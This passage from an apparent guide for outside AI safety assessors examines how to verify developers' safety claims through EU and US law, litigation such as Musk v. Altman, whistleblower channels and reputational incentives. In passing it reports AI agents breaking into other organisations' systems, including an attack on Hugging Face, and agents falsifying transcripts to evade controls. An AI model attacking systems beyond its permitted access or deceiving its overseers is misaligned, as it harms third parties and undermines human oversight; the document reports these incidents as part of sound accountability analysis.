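OpenAI and Anthropic had given the AI Office documents about the summer's incidents, in which their models broke into other organisations' systems. The office judged these voluntary disclosures insufficient and used its legal power to send both companies formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a report by Euronews. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported that by 6 December the Commission was "currently assessing" their replies and could open formal investigations that month. The public does not yet know whether any of the replies contradicted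 the companies' earlier statements.

The extent of the power is also uncertain. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of an unreleased research model, and the Act's rules for general-purpose models mainly cover models that companies put on the European market. A developer could argue that the Commission has no right to ask about other models, which are also the ones outsiders know least about.

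An independent assessor can't use Article 91 herself, but she can ask a developer to show her what it told the Commission, and Article 91 doesn't forbid the developer from sharing its own answer. Suppose an employee tells her that outside testers get full access to the company's models. If the company has already had to answer the Commission's question about that access, she can ask to see the relevant page, and if the company refuses, she should ask why. She could also take a specific doubt to the AI Office, which has launched a complaint tool.

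### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 mostly works by requiring developers to publish documents or submit them to the state. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four main duties for developers of the most advanced models: publish a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state, and report critical safety incidents. The law also protects some employees who report dangers and prohibits certain false statements about risk.

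The risk assessments are the most useful of these for checking unrecorded claims, because they cover models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must send them to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, according to the Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. But developers write the assessments themselves and send the state only summaries. The public cannot obtain these summaries, because developers submit them confidentially and California's public records law does not apply to them, according to a description of the bill published by Plural Policy. An outsider therefore cannot use the filings to check what a company told her, though she can ask the company for a copy.

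Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, on 27 March 2026, and it will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The text is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with over 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and send summaries of internal risk assessments, normally every three months, to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

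The definition of an incident is narrow. Three of its four categories require death, injury or actual harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls and so materially increases catastrophic risk, except in tests designed to provoke such behaviour. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably have to fit this fourth category. OpenAI's agents did falsify transcripts, but lawyers could argue at length about whether that was enough.

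The first version of New York's RAISE Act would have let the attorney general see developers' full safety protocols while the public saw redacted copies, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final version has no such clause. It requires each large developer to give the state a contact for official inquiries but does not specify which documents the contact must hand over. Developers must also describe and justify each redaction, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years, so it should still exist if the attorney general sues.

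She can sue a large developer that fails to file, fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety framework. In a suit on that last ground, a court could examine whether the company followed its process as it claimed. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, $3 million is 0.015% of revenue, or one two-hundredth of the EU's maximum penalty. New York's new office can also add reporting requirements to those the law now lists.

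| Legal power | Who can use it | What they can get | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | The European Commission | Documents, written answers and access to models | First requests sent in August; Commission assessing replies |
| SB 53 | California's emergency office receives filings | Summaries of internal risk assessments; incident reports | In force; filings confidential |
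| RAISE Act | New York's financial regulator receives filings; the attorney general can sue | Similar filings, plus details of ownership | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| American civil lawsuit | Anyone with a case the court accepts | Internal records and sworn testimony relevant to the case | Used in *Musk v. Altman* |

### Musk v. Altman

In an American civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a stage called discovery. Each side can also question witnesses under oath in recorded sessions called depositions. A witness who knowingly lies about something important risks prosecution for perjury. The lawyers asking the questions want to find a contradiction, which is rarely true of the interviewer in an interview that a developer has agreed to host.

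The fullest public evidence about how OpenAI, a leading AI company, handled its own safety reviews came from a lawsuit on a different subject. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company, Sam Altman, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Microsoft in 2024, accusing them of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. The trial began in federal court in Oakland, California, in April 2026 (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). Musk wanted tens of billions of dollars in damages, the reversal of OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company, and the removal of Altman and Brockman, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The safety reviews came up because much of the testimony was about whether Musk and Altman were trustworthy.

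Discovery also produced messages that were not written for court. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board removed Altman, he texted Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction. She replied, "Sam this is very bad" (Fortune, 2026). Few executives would have volunteered this exchange, though it does not prove anything about safety reviews.

### The legal department's supposed exemption

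OpenAI had a deployment safety board, an internal group that reviewed new models before release. In a video deposition that the jury saw in early May, Murati said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through this board. A lawyer asked her whether, "as you understand it", Altman had been telling the truth. She said no, according to *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) and other reports.

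Murati had checked the claim at the time with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel, whose account did not match Altman's. She then sent the model through the board anyway, according to TokenFeed's *the ceo of the ai safety company allegedly lied about ai safety*.

Altman had attributed a decision to particular people, so she checked with the person in charge of them. An outside assessor who is told that "legal approved it" or "the security team signed off" can likewise ask to speak to the head of that team, preferably before whoever made the claim has time to brief them.

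Murati's testimony is good evidence that Altman's and Kwon's accounts differed, because she heard both. It is weaker evidence that Altman lied, though some headlines put it that way. He might have misunderstood a lawyer or heard from someone in the legal department other than Kwon, and Murati was not present for every conversation he had with a lawyer. A written opinion or an email from the department would be stronger evidence than her testimony, and there ought to be a written record if the department did exempt a model from a safety review.

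The review also took place. If OpenAI had told an assessor that this model went through the board, the statement would have been true, and she would have had no reason to suspect that the chief executive had told a colleague the review was unnecessary.

### Three features and a release in India

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who were on the board that removed Altman, also gave evidence. Former directors described Altman's claim about the three GPT-4 features, only one of which the safety committee had approved. Unlike most assurances about safety, his statement was precise enough to check against the committee's approvals.

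Another witness described a release in India that went ahead before the safety review. To check a case like this, an assessor needs to know when users in India first got access and when the reviewers finished. She should also ask when users anywhere first got access, because a company that says it reviewed a model "before launch" may mean only the main launch, which can come weeks after a limited trial with a partner.

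This evidence took years to become public. When the directors removed Altman in November 2023, they explained only that he had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The trial took place about two and a half years later, more than three years after the claim about the GPT-4 features. Hagey's book had reported that claim in 2025, so for its readers the trial mainly added sworn testimony from people who were there. The Verge (2026) described the evidence as the public's first concrete look behind the scenes of Altman's removal.

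### OpenAI's answer and the verdict

OpenAI argued that the lawsuit was mainly Musk's attempt to undermine a competitor of his AI company, xAI. Altman testified that becoming a for-profit company was the only way to raise enough money to build powerful AI safely. He also said that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and had pushed for a controlling stake or a merger with Tesla, Musk's car company. Even if all of this is true, it doesn't establish what the legal department said about the model.

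Murati's description of her complaint is more favorable to OpenAI, because she said she was criticizing how Altman managed the company. She described a chief executive whose word she could not rely on. That is a serious problem for anyone trying to check his statements, but it is not a claim that OpenAI released a dangerous model.

OpenAI won the case, but the dispute was about the company's mission and structure, so the verdict does not establish whether Altman told Murati the truth. Neither the verdict nor the testimony proves whether OpenAI's reviews were sound.

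### California's suit against OpenAI

The next large set of records may come from a case directly about safety. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state alleges the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

To prove that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack, California would want to know what the company's staff knew beforehand. It could request earlier incident reports, engineers' warnings, and the messages in which managers decided how to isolate the agents. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research had no mandate to examine most of this, but California's lawyers can ask about the months before the attack and the people in charge.

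The suit is useful even before anyone hands over a document, because a company in litigation has to preserve relevant records, including chat messages it would otherwise delete automatically. But OpenAI can contest requests for documents, or settle. If it settles, the public might learn of a payment and some promises but see very few of the records, unless the settlement requires their publication.

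### Delay, secrecy and the witnesses' motives

Legal power is slow compared with the pace of model releases. A developer that releases a major model about every 110 days would release eight between Altman's removal and the trial. An assessor preparing a grade for next month cannot wait for a court, but she can use old testimony to decide how far to trust the same people now. The EU's requests have moved faster, with replies under assessment within four months.

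Much of what a court obtains also stays secret. Judges often issue protective orders, which limit who may read confidential documents and how they may use them. Lawyers for both sides may then know whether a safety claim is true while assessors do not. The documents most likely to become public are those a party uses at trial, and each party chooses those to win its case, so Musk's lawyers had no reason to show the jury safety reviews that went smoothly.

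The witnesses had interests of their own. Murati now runs Thinking Machines Lab, a rival AI company. Toner and McCauley had voted to remove Altman and had reason to defend that decision. Altman was defending his job. An oath discourages outright lies, but it does much less to prevent selective memory or bias from a sincere grudge. Murati's evidence is somewhat more credible because it did not all favour one side. Bloomberg Government reported that she also recalled Musk "creating chaos" among OpenAI's executives. The former directors' account of the GPT-4 features would be easier to rely on if it could be checked against the committee's approvals.

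Someone also has to know what to ask for. Murati knew which lawyer to contact, and Toner was on a board entitled to answers. An official in Brussels who had never heard of the deployment safety board could have sent OpenAI a long list of questions without asking whether anyone had tried to exempt a model from that board's review.

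## Whistleblower channels

An employee who served on a developer's internal review board could quickly tell an outsider whether anyone had tried to avoid its review. A whistleblower channel lets such an employee report a false claim with some protection from retaliation. An assessor can check any report she receives through the channel, and can also judge how much evidence the absence of reports provides.

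### From an insider to a finding

Whistleblowing is a weaker check on unrecorded claims than on public ones, because employees may not know what was claimed. For example, an executive might tell an assessor in a private meeting that the developer reviewed all six models it released between January and June. An engineer who knows that the April release had no review may never find out about the claim. If the claim were public, any employee could read it and see that it was wrong.

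If the engineer does hear of the claim, he will probably raise it inside the company first. In the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026*, whistleblowers who bypassed the formal reporting line most often told their direct supervisor (32%). The supervisor might decide that the April release was too minor to need a review, and the report would stop there. If he passes it on, the compliance staff will ask whether the company broke its own policy, but probably not what an executive told the assessor. The company may then carry out the review in July but leave the assessor believing the original claim.

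A regulator can demand the review and punish a false answer, but only if the matter falls under a law it enforces. Misleading a private rater often doesn't break such a law. A regulator that investigates may also keep its findings confidential.

The assessor knows exactly what the company claimed, so she would see the contradiction at once. But she can't force the company to hand over records, and her confidentiality agreement may stop her from publishing what she learns. A journalist usually hasn't signed such an agreement, but he may never be able to run the story without a document or a second source. The engineer takes a bigger legal risk by talking to either of them than by talking to a regulator, because whistleblower laws mostly protect reports to managers and public authorities.

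### Who exposes corporate fraud

Nobody has counted how often employees of AI developers expose false safety claims, but researchers have studied how often employees expose corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) examined reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits and removed those against smaller or foreign companies, those that judges had dismissed, those settled for less than $3 million and others that looked weak, which left 216 cases. For each case, they read roughly 800 news articles to find out who first exposed the fraud.

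In the October 2009 version of the paper, Dyck and colleagues report that someone other than the company's board or management exposed 152 of the frauds. Employees exposed 17% of the 152, more than any other group. Auditors exposed about 10%, and the SEC, the American financial regulator, exposed 7%. Employees' true share may be higher, because some may have secretly tipped off the journalists and others who got the credit.

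In 45% of the fraud cases that employees exposed, the whistleblower did not come forward by name. Of those who did, 82% alleged that the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their job. Several said, "If I had to do it over again, I wouldn't". Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15% of auditors whose client's fraud came to light another way. An AI assessor who depends on a developer for access has reason to fear losing that access after exposing a problem.

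Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to expose fraud. Under American law, people who expose fraud against the government receive between 15% and 30% of what it recovers, and the successful claimants in Dyck and colleagues' study collected $46.7 million on average. These rewards are most often available in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry and 14% in the others. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the job protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 had any effect, though their data covered only the first two years or so after it passed. An employee of an AI developer who exposes a false safety claim will usually get job protection at best, and no reward.

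The ACFE's figures are more recent and look more encouraging. Its members submitted 2,402 fraud cases they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, from 143 countries and territories. Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, compared with 15% for internal audits and 2% for external audits. Employees sent 55% of the tips, so employee tips uncovered about a quarter of all cases. At organisations with a formal reporting line, the typical fraud lasted 11 months and cost $100,000. At those without one, it lasted 17 months and cost $150,000, although organisations that set up reporting lines may also be better run in other ways.

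However, most of the ACFE's cases involved people stealing from their employer, which would want to know about the theft, whereas a false safety claim benefits the employer. The closest comparison in the study is the 6% of cases in which someone falsified the organisation's accounts. These typically lasted 24 months, twice the median for all cases. Neither study can include frauds that nobody discovered.

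### The law in December 2026

California's SB 53 protects some employees who go to the authorities. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, an employee can report that a developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the law. Developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such concerns and update the employee monthly on the investigation.

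The first of those grounds requires a very large danger. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives the threshold as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The second may be more useful here, because SB 53 prohibits some false statements about risk, and an employee who reports one of them would be reporting a violation. But the law covers only employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A payroll clerk who knew that the company had exaggerated the size of its safety team would not be covered.

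Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive covers contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. It also protects some disclosures to the press, for example when the authorities have failed to act or the public is in imminent danger. Since November 2025, the AI Office has run an online tool that lets insiders report suspected breaches anonymously and exchange messages with officials.

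A company can be fined for giving a false answer to the European Commission's formal request for information, so an engineer who knows that his company did this has a clear reason to use the whistleblower tool. Making the same false statement to a private assessor might not breach the AI Act. An engineer in San Francisco may also find it hard to enforce European protections against an American employer.

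The United States has no federal law specifically for AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in the U.S. Congress in May 2025. PolicySoup's legislative tracker page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, lists the bill as still in committee. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress was still working on in early December. A broader discussion draft, U.S. Congress' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), includes a section on retaliation.

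Grassley's bill would protect someone who reports a "substantial and specific" danger even if the company has broken no law. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but point out gaps. The bill covers a developer's employees and contractors, but probably not the staff of outside evaluators. An evaluator's researcher who saw a developer report test results selectively might have no protection. The bill also leaves out disclosures to the public and violations of state AI laws. The employee would also have to show that the company "failed to appropriately respond" to the danger, which the company could dispute by pointing to almost any response.

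Many whistleblower cases can be decided by which employees the law covers. According to Gitau and colleagues, officials dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints under Sarbanes-Oxley, many because the person worked for a listed company's private subsidiary rather than the company itself.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. If they refused, its documents allowed it to take away equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The agreement was confidential, so people who signed it could not explain their silence. An assessor who heard no complaints from former staff in 2023 could easily have taken this as a good sign.

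After journalists revealed the terms, OpenAI apologised and removed the clause from its standard exit documents. It also released former employees from the promise, unless the company had made the same promise to them. OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's vested equity and never would. That may well be true, but a threat can silence people even if the company never carries it out. Sam Altman said he had not known about the provision, although his signature was on company documents that gave OpenAI wide powers over employees' equity.

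In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

The next month, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements with its staff. They alleged that the agreements made no exception for reports to the SEC and required employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also alleged that employees had to give up the payments the law offers to whistleblowers. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

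An employee who read the terms as the complaint described them would have had good reason to stay silent, though OpenAI may have meant no harm. Some observers suspected that it had used a typical Silicon Valley agreement without consulting the kind of lawyer a bank would employ.

Senators also asked OpenAI whether it would give up other ways to penalise critics, such as excluding them from the private sales where employees can sell their equity. OpenAI replied by repeating that it would not cancel vested equity. That did not answer the question, because equity in a private company is of little use to someone who cannot sell it.

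In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature for ChatGPT. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that the decision was unrelated to the concerns she had raised. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and her former colleagues may not be able to either. Some of them will be more cautious about raising concerns as a result.

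### Meta's action against a former director

Meta has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, who published a critical memoir, *Careless People*, in 2025. Meta argued that the book broke the agreement, which she had signed when she left. An arbitrator issued an emergency ruling that prohibits her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. By June 2026 her lawyer was saying that he could not promote the book either.

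Meta dismissed the book as a mixture of old stories and false accusations. The emergency ruling concerned what the whistleblower had agreed not to say, and did not decide whose account of events at Facebook was true. So an assessor shouldn't treat a company's win in a case like this as evidence against the whistleblower's account.

The case is not about AI safety testing, but Meta's AI researchers can read about it. If Meta tells an assessor that its staff are free to speak up, the assessor should ask for a copy of its current exit agreement.

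### What company policies cover now

For the 2026 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute scored companies' whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on 29 points. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. None of the other five scored above 1. These are the points that matter most to an assessor:

| Does the policy… | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
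| protect reports that the company deceived outside evaluators, regulators or the public? | 10 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| protect reports to outside AI safety bodies and regulators? | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| state that exit and confidentiality agreements can't block safety reports? | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| let an anonymous reporter exchange messages with investigators? | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| protect disclosure to the media as a last resort? | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
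| require checks for retaliation for a year after an investigation? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scores for Google and Meta depend partly on the companies' answers to the institute's survey, because neither has published its full policy. The scores also rate written promises, and no company earned any points for measuring how well its system works, for example by tracking cases of retaliation or asking whistleblowers about their experience. So an assessor cannot tell from any of these policies whether employees use or trust the channel.

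Still, going by the first row, company policy at Anthropic, Google and Meta should protect an employee who reports that a manager misled an assessor. An assessor could ask OpenAI to add the same protection before relying on its answers.

### What silence is worth

Suppose an assessor has a 30% suspicion that a claim is false. If it is false, 20 insiders know, and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it to her. The chance that none of them does is 0.98 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 67%, so she would get a report about a third of the time. Suppose also that nobody reports a true claim as false. If she hears nothing, Bayes' rule gives:

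P(false | silence) = (0.30 × 0.67) ÷ (0.30 × 0.67 + 0.70 × 1) ≈ 0.22

Silence lowers her suspicion only from 30% to about 22%. The effect depends heavily on how many people know and how willing they are to talk:

| Insiders who would know | Suspicion after silence if each has a 2% chance of reporting | If each has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | 24% |
| 20 | 22% | 5% |
| 200 | 1% | Almost zero |

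The bottom row is very reassuring only if each person decides independently, and an exit agreement like OpenAI's affects everyone at once. Suppose there is an even chance that the company's contracts frighten all its staff into silence. If they don't, each insider has a 4% chance of reporting, so the average is still 2%. Silence from 20 people now leaves the assessor's suspicion at 24%, little changed, but silence from 200 leaves it at 18% instead of 1%. Beyond a certain point, she learns more by reading the contracts than by finding out that more people knew.

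She should also count only the reports that would reach her. If three-quarters of them stay inside the company, each of the 20 insiders has a 0.5% chance of telling her, and hearing nothing lowers her suspicion only to 28%. All these reporting rates are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones.

### Putting one claim to the staff

The assessor can learn more from insiders' silence if she tells them what the developer has claimed and asks them whether it is true. She needs the developer's cooperation to do this, and she should start with the written version of the claim that she and the speaker agreed on.

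1. She asks the developer for a list of everyone who would know whether the claim is true, including people who have left. She compares it with the names on documents she already has, in case the developer has left out an awkward colleague.
2. The developer tells these people in writing that they may contradict the claim, and that it will not use any confidentiality or non-disparagement agreement against them for doing so.
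3. She sends each of them the claim and asks for one of three answers: true, false or don't know. The answers go straight to her, outside the company's systems.
4. She asks everyone to reply by the same date, so that sending a reply does not mark anyone out as a critic.

If this raised each person's chance of contradicting a false claim from 2% to 10%, then hearing no objection from 20 people would lower her suspicion from 30% to 5%. The true chance might be higher than 10%, since many people who would never start a complaint will answer a direct question honestly. But managers might tell staff what to answer, or all 20 might have heard the same mistaken briefing. Those who answer "true" should also say whether they saw the event themselves.

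A developer could reasonably worry that employees would reveal secrets in their replies, so the replies should be limited to the three fixed answers. A developer confident in its claim has little to lose by letting the staff whose work it describes see it. If it refuses, the assessor should ask why, and give the claim less weight if she gets no good answer.

### Checking a report without exposing its source

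Suppose the engineer tells the assessor that the April release had no review. If she asks the company for that review the next morning, managers will guess that someone has talked, and they may know who. She should first ask him how many other people know, whether he has already complained to anyone inside the company, and what he would be willing to let her do.

Then she can make a request she might have made anyway, for the reviews of all six releases and the log that shows when each model went into service. If the company has made 40 releases and she would normally check a sample, she can include April in it. She can't apply the earlier sampling arithmetic to the result, because she did not choose April at random. It also helps to wait a few weeks or make the request part of a regular review, provided the company will not delete anything in the meantime.

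She should not quote the engineer or repeat his phrasing. If he sends her a document, she should be wary of showing it to the company, because its wording or hidden data may reveal whose copy it was. She should keep his name out of the files that hold the rest of her work, because a leaked list of sources would be far more dangerous than the test results that METR accidentally exposed.

If the company cannot produce a review for April, she can publish that fact without mentioning a whistleblower, and the company can respond to it. She knew where to look because of the engineer's report, but her finding depends on the company's own records, so readers don't have to trust the engineer to accept it.

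### Mistaken reports and interested sources

The engineer may be wrong, perhaps because another team did the review without telling him. In the earlier example, suppose that when a claim is true, each of the 20 insiders still has a 0.1% chance of mistakenly reporting it as false. A single report then raises the assessor's suspicion that the claim is false from 30% to 88%. If each insider's chance is 0.5%, the report raises that suspicion only to 60%. Insiders are more likely to be mistaken about a vague claim, such as that safety staff have real influence, than about whether a dated document exists.

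A source who reports that a developer's claim is false may want revenge, a settlement or an advantage for a new employer, but the people with the strongest motives often know the most. In the fraud study, employees exposed far more cases in the industry where they could earn millions by doing so, even after the researchers excluded suits that looked frivolous. A motive is therefore a reason to ask for documents rather than dismiss the report.

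It also helps to keep the original report separate from any complaint about retaliation. A Google employee in London reported a manager whom the company later sacked for gross misconduct. When she lost her own job and sued, a tribunal dismissed her claims, including that Google had punished her for whistleblowing. The ruling did not make her report about the manager less accurate. An employee of an AI developer might likewise lose a case about why the company fired him and still be right that it skipped a review.

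### Small teams

Cases are hardest when only two or three people know the truth. This is true of many important safety decisions, because few people attend the meetings where they are made. The assessor then learns almost nothing from silence, as the first row of the table shows, and anyone who speaks up is easy to identify. Even a routine request for all six reviews could expose a source who was the only person to object to the April release.

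In that situation the source should decide whether she goes ahead, since he would be harmed most if the company found out. He might prefer to go to a regulator, which can demand the records without saying who prompted the request and may be able to give him legal protection. Or he might ask her to wait until more people know.

An assessor may have to leave a whistleblower's report out of her published work, but she doesn't have to give the company credit for its unrecorded claim. If her rule is that no claim improves a grade without supporting records, she can apply it here as usual, and the company will have no reason to suspect that anyone talked to her.

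## Reputational bonding

An assessor without access to a developer's records or staff can still ask what the developer would lose if its claim proved false. Reputational bonding means staking something valuable, usually a good name, on a claim. A developer that lies risks losing what it staked, so its willingness to make a bonded claim is some evidence that the claim is true.

### When a lie pays

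Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked why companies keep promises that no court will enforce, such as a promise that a hamburger will taste good. They assumed that managers care only about money. A company that sells poor goods at the price of good ones makes a quick profit, but in their model every customer hears about it and stops buying. The company therefore stays honest only if the future profits it would lose are worth more than the quick profit.

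Reputation can keep a company honest only if the company has something to lose. If competition has pushed prices down to cost, a company earns nothing extra from loyal customers, and cheating is always more profitable. Klein and Leffler concluded that customers have to pay somewhat more than the competitive price to get goods of the promised quality. They also thought that heavy spending on advertising, or on equipment the company couldn't resell, was a good sign, because a company that loses its customers loses that money too.

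Cheats in this model always get caught. Companies that make false safety claims may not, so the condition for honesty needs another term:

gain from lying < chance of exposure × loss on exposure

Suppose a large customer wants to see a good grade from an assessor, and a developer would gain $50 million by falsely telling the assessor that it had reviewed a model before release. If the lie came out, the developer would lose $100 million in profit every year from then on, which has a present value of $2 billion at an interest rate of 5%.

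| Chance of exposure | Expected loss | Does a $50 million lie pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $200 million | No |
| 2.5% | $50 million | It breaks even |
| 1% | $20 million | Yes |

The chance of exposure depends partly on whether the claim is on the record. Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody discovers the review never happened. If the developer made the claim in public, that discovery exposes the lie. If the claim was off the record, perhaps only one such discovery in ten exposes it, because few people know of the claim and the assessor may be unable to repeat it. The chance of exposure is then 1%, so the same company gains by lying.

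The loss also shrinks if the company cares less about the distant future. A developer that expects the next few years to decide who leads in AI might discount later profits at 20% a year instead of 5%. Losing $100 million a year would then cost it $500 million in today's money, so the lie breaks even at as high as a 10% chance of exposure. An executive who expects to leave before anyone finds out has even less to lose.

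### Losses after fraud and after pollution

Companies can lose a great deal when customers or investors catch them lying. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied all 585 companies that American authorities pursued for misrepresenting their finances between 1978 and 2002. On average, these companies lost 38% of their market value as the news came out. About a quarter of the fall came from investors correcting for the inflated accounts, and about 9% from the legal penalties they expected. Karpoff, Lee and Martin attribute the remaining two-thirds to lost reputation, meaning that customers, suppliers and investors would deal with the company on worse terms.

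Lost reputation therefore cost the average company about 25% of its market value. At that rate, a developer worth $100 billion would lose $25 billion, and even a 1% chance of that loss would outweigh the $50 million gain. The losses were larger at companies that relied more on unwritten understandings with the people they dealt with, which fits Klein and Leffler's theory. But the researchers calculated the reputational loss by subtracting the other two parts from the total, so it may include things they failed to measure. The study also covers only companies that got caught, and the number that escaped detection is unknown.

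Polluters seem to lose far less. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies' shares fell after news of a violation by about as much as the legal penalties would explain, leaving no reputational loss distinguishable from zero. A summary of the study by the asset manager Mirova, also titled *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, gives the average fall after a first report as 1.69%, in a sample of 478 violations between 1980 and 2000. Mirova suggests that social media and newer disclosure rules may have made polluters' reputations more fragile since then, but Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis with more recent data and still found no significant reputational loss.

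This is probably because people who live downstream of a factory often buy nothing from its owner, so they have no business to take away. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, found the same divide among companies that British financial regulators had penalised. Reputational losses averaged nearly nine times the fines, but they followed misconduct that harmed customers or investors, not misconduct that harmed third parties.

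False safety claims by AI developers can harm their customers or people who do no business with them. If a developer lies about how it protects business customers' data, the victims can cancel their contracts, as they can after accounting fraud. If it lies about testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, most victims of an attack would have no business to withdraw, as with pollution. So reputation probably gives the public the least protection against the false claims that could do the most harm.

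This may be too pessimistic, because AI developers also depend on a small number of skilled researchers, some of whom care a lot about safety and could work for a rival. A customer who learns that a company lied about weapons tests may also stop believing what it says about data. An assessor can roughly gauge the bond's strength by asking which customers, investors or employees chose the company partly because of the claim. If she can't find any, she should assume the company would lose little if the claim proved false.

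### Theranos's borrowed reputation

A company with little reputation of its own can borrow other people's. Theranos, which Elizabeth Holmes founded in 2003, claimed it could run accurate blood tests on a drop from a finger prick. Its 12-person board included two former secretaries of state, Henry Kissinger and George Shultz, and General James Mattis. Fortune (2015) pointed out that Theranos had assembled this board for its government connections rather than its understanding of the technology.

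The directors had a lot to lose, but a bond deters only people who know or suspect that a claim is false. Shultz and another director, the retired admiral Gary Roughead, testified in 2017 that they had believed Theranos ran all its tests on its own technology. In fact, its device never ran more than 12 types of test on patients' blood, and the company used other manufacturers' machines for the rest. According to Axios (2017), neither man looked into the technology even after news reports raised serious questions about it. Directors normally rely on managers for technical facts, but because these two did so, their presence on the board was almost no evidence that the device worked.

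Holmes also used the names of companies that had not agreed to help her. In April 2010 she sent the pharmacy chain Walgreens three reports, which she described as independent assessments by the drug companies Pfizer, GlaxoSmithKline and Schering-Plough. She had added the companies' logos herself. Their representatives testified that the companies had neither validated the technology nor authorised the use of the logos, as Judge Nguyen noted when upholding Holmes's conviction (2025, *USA v. Holmes*). According to the prosecutors, Pfizer had found a report from Theranos "not believable" (Colthurst, Yelovich and Volkar, 2023, *Brief for the United States as Appellee*).

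Walgreens believed that Pfizer had written or approved one of the reports. It invested in Theranos and in 2013 began offering the company's tests in its shops, which impressed later investors. Kissinger asked his estate lawyer, Daniel Mosley, to vet the company. Mosley called the supposed Pfizer report the most extensive evidence that the technology was reliable, and invested his own money. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that he also introduced Holmes to members of the Walton, DeVos and Cox families, which helped Theranos raise $350 million. To the families, an experienced lawyer's recommendation must have looked like an independent check, but his best evidence was a document that Holmes had doctored, which one call to Pfizer would probably have revealed.

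In November 2013, Theranos had about $15 million in cash and was spending up to $2 million a week. A company that may run out of money in two months has hardly any future profits to lose, so Klein and Leffler's condition fails even if exposure is likely. An assessor should be especially careful with assurances from a developer that urgently needs funding.

AI developers also like to mention respected advisers and outside testers. The assessor should ask each of them what they examined, who gave it to them and whether they know the developer is using their name.

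### The White House commitments

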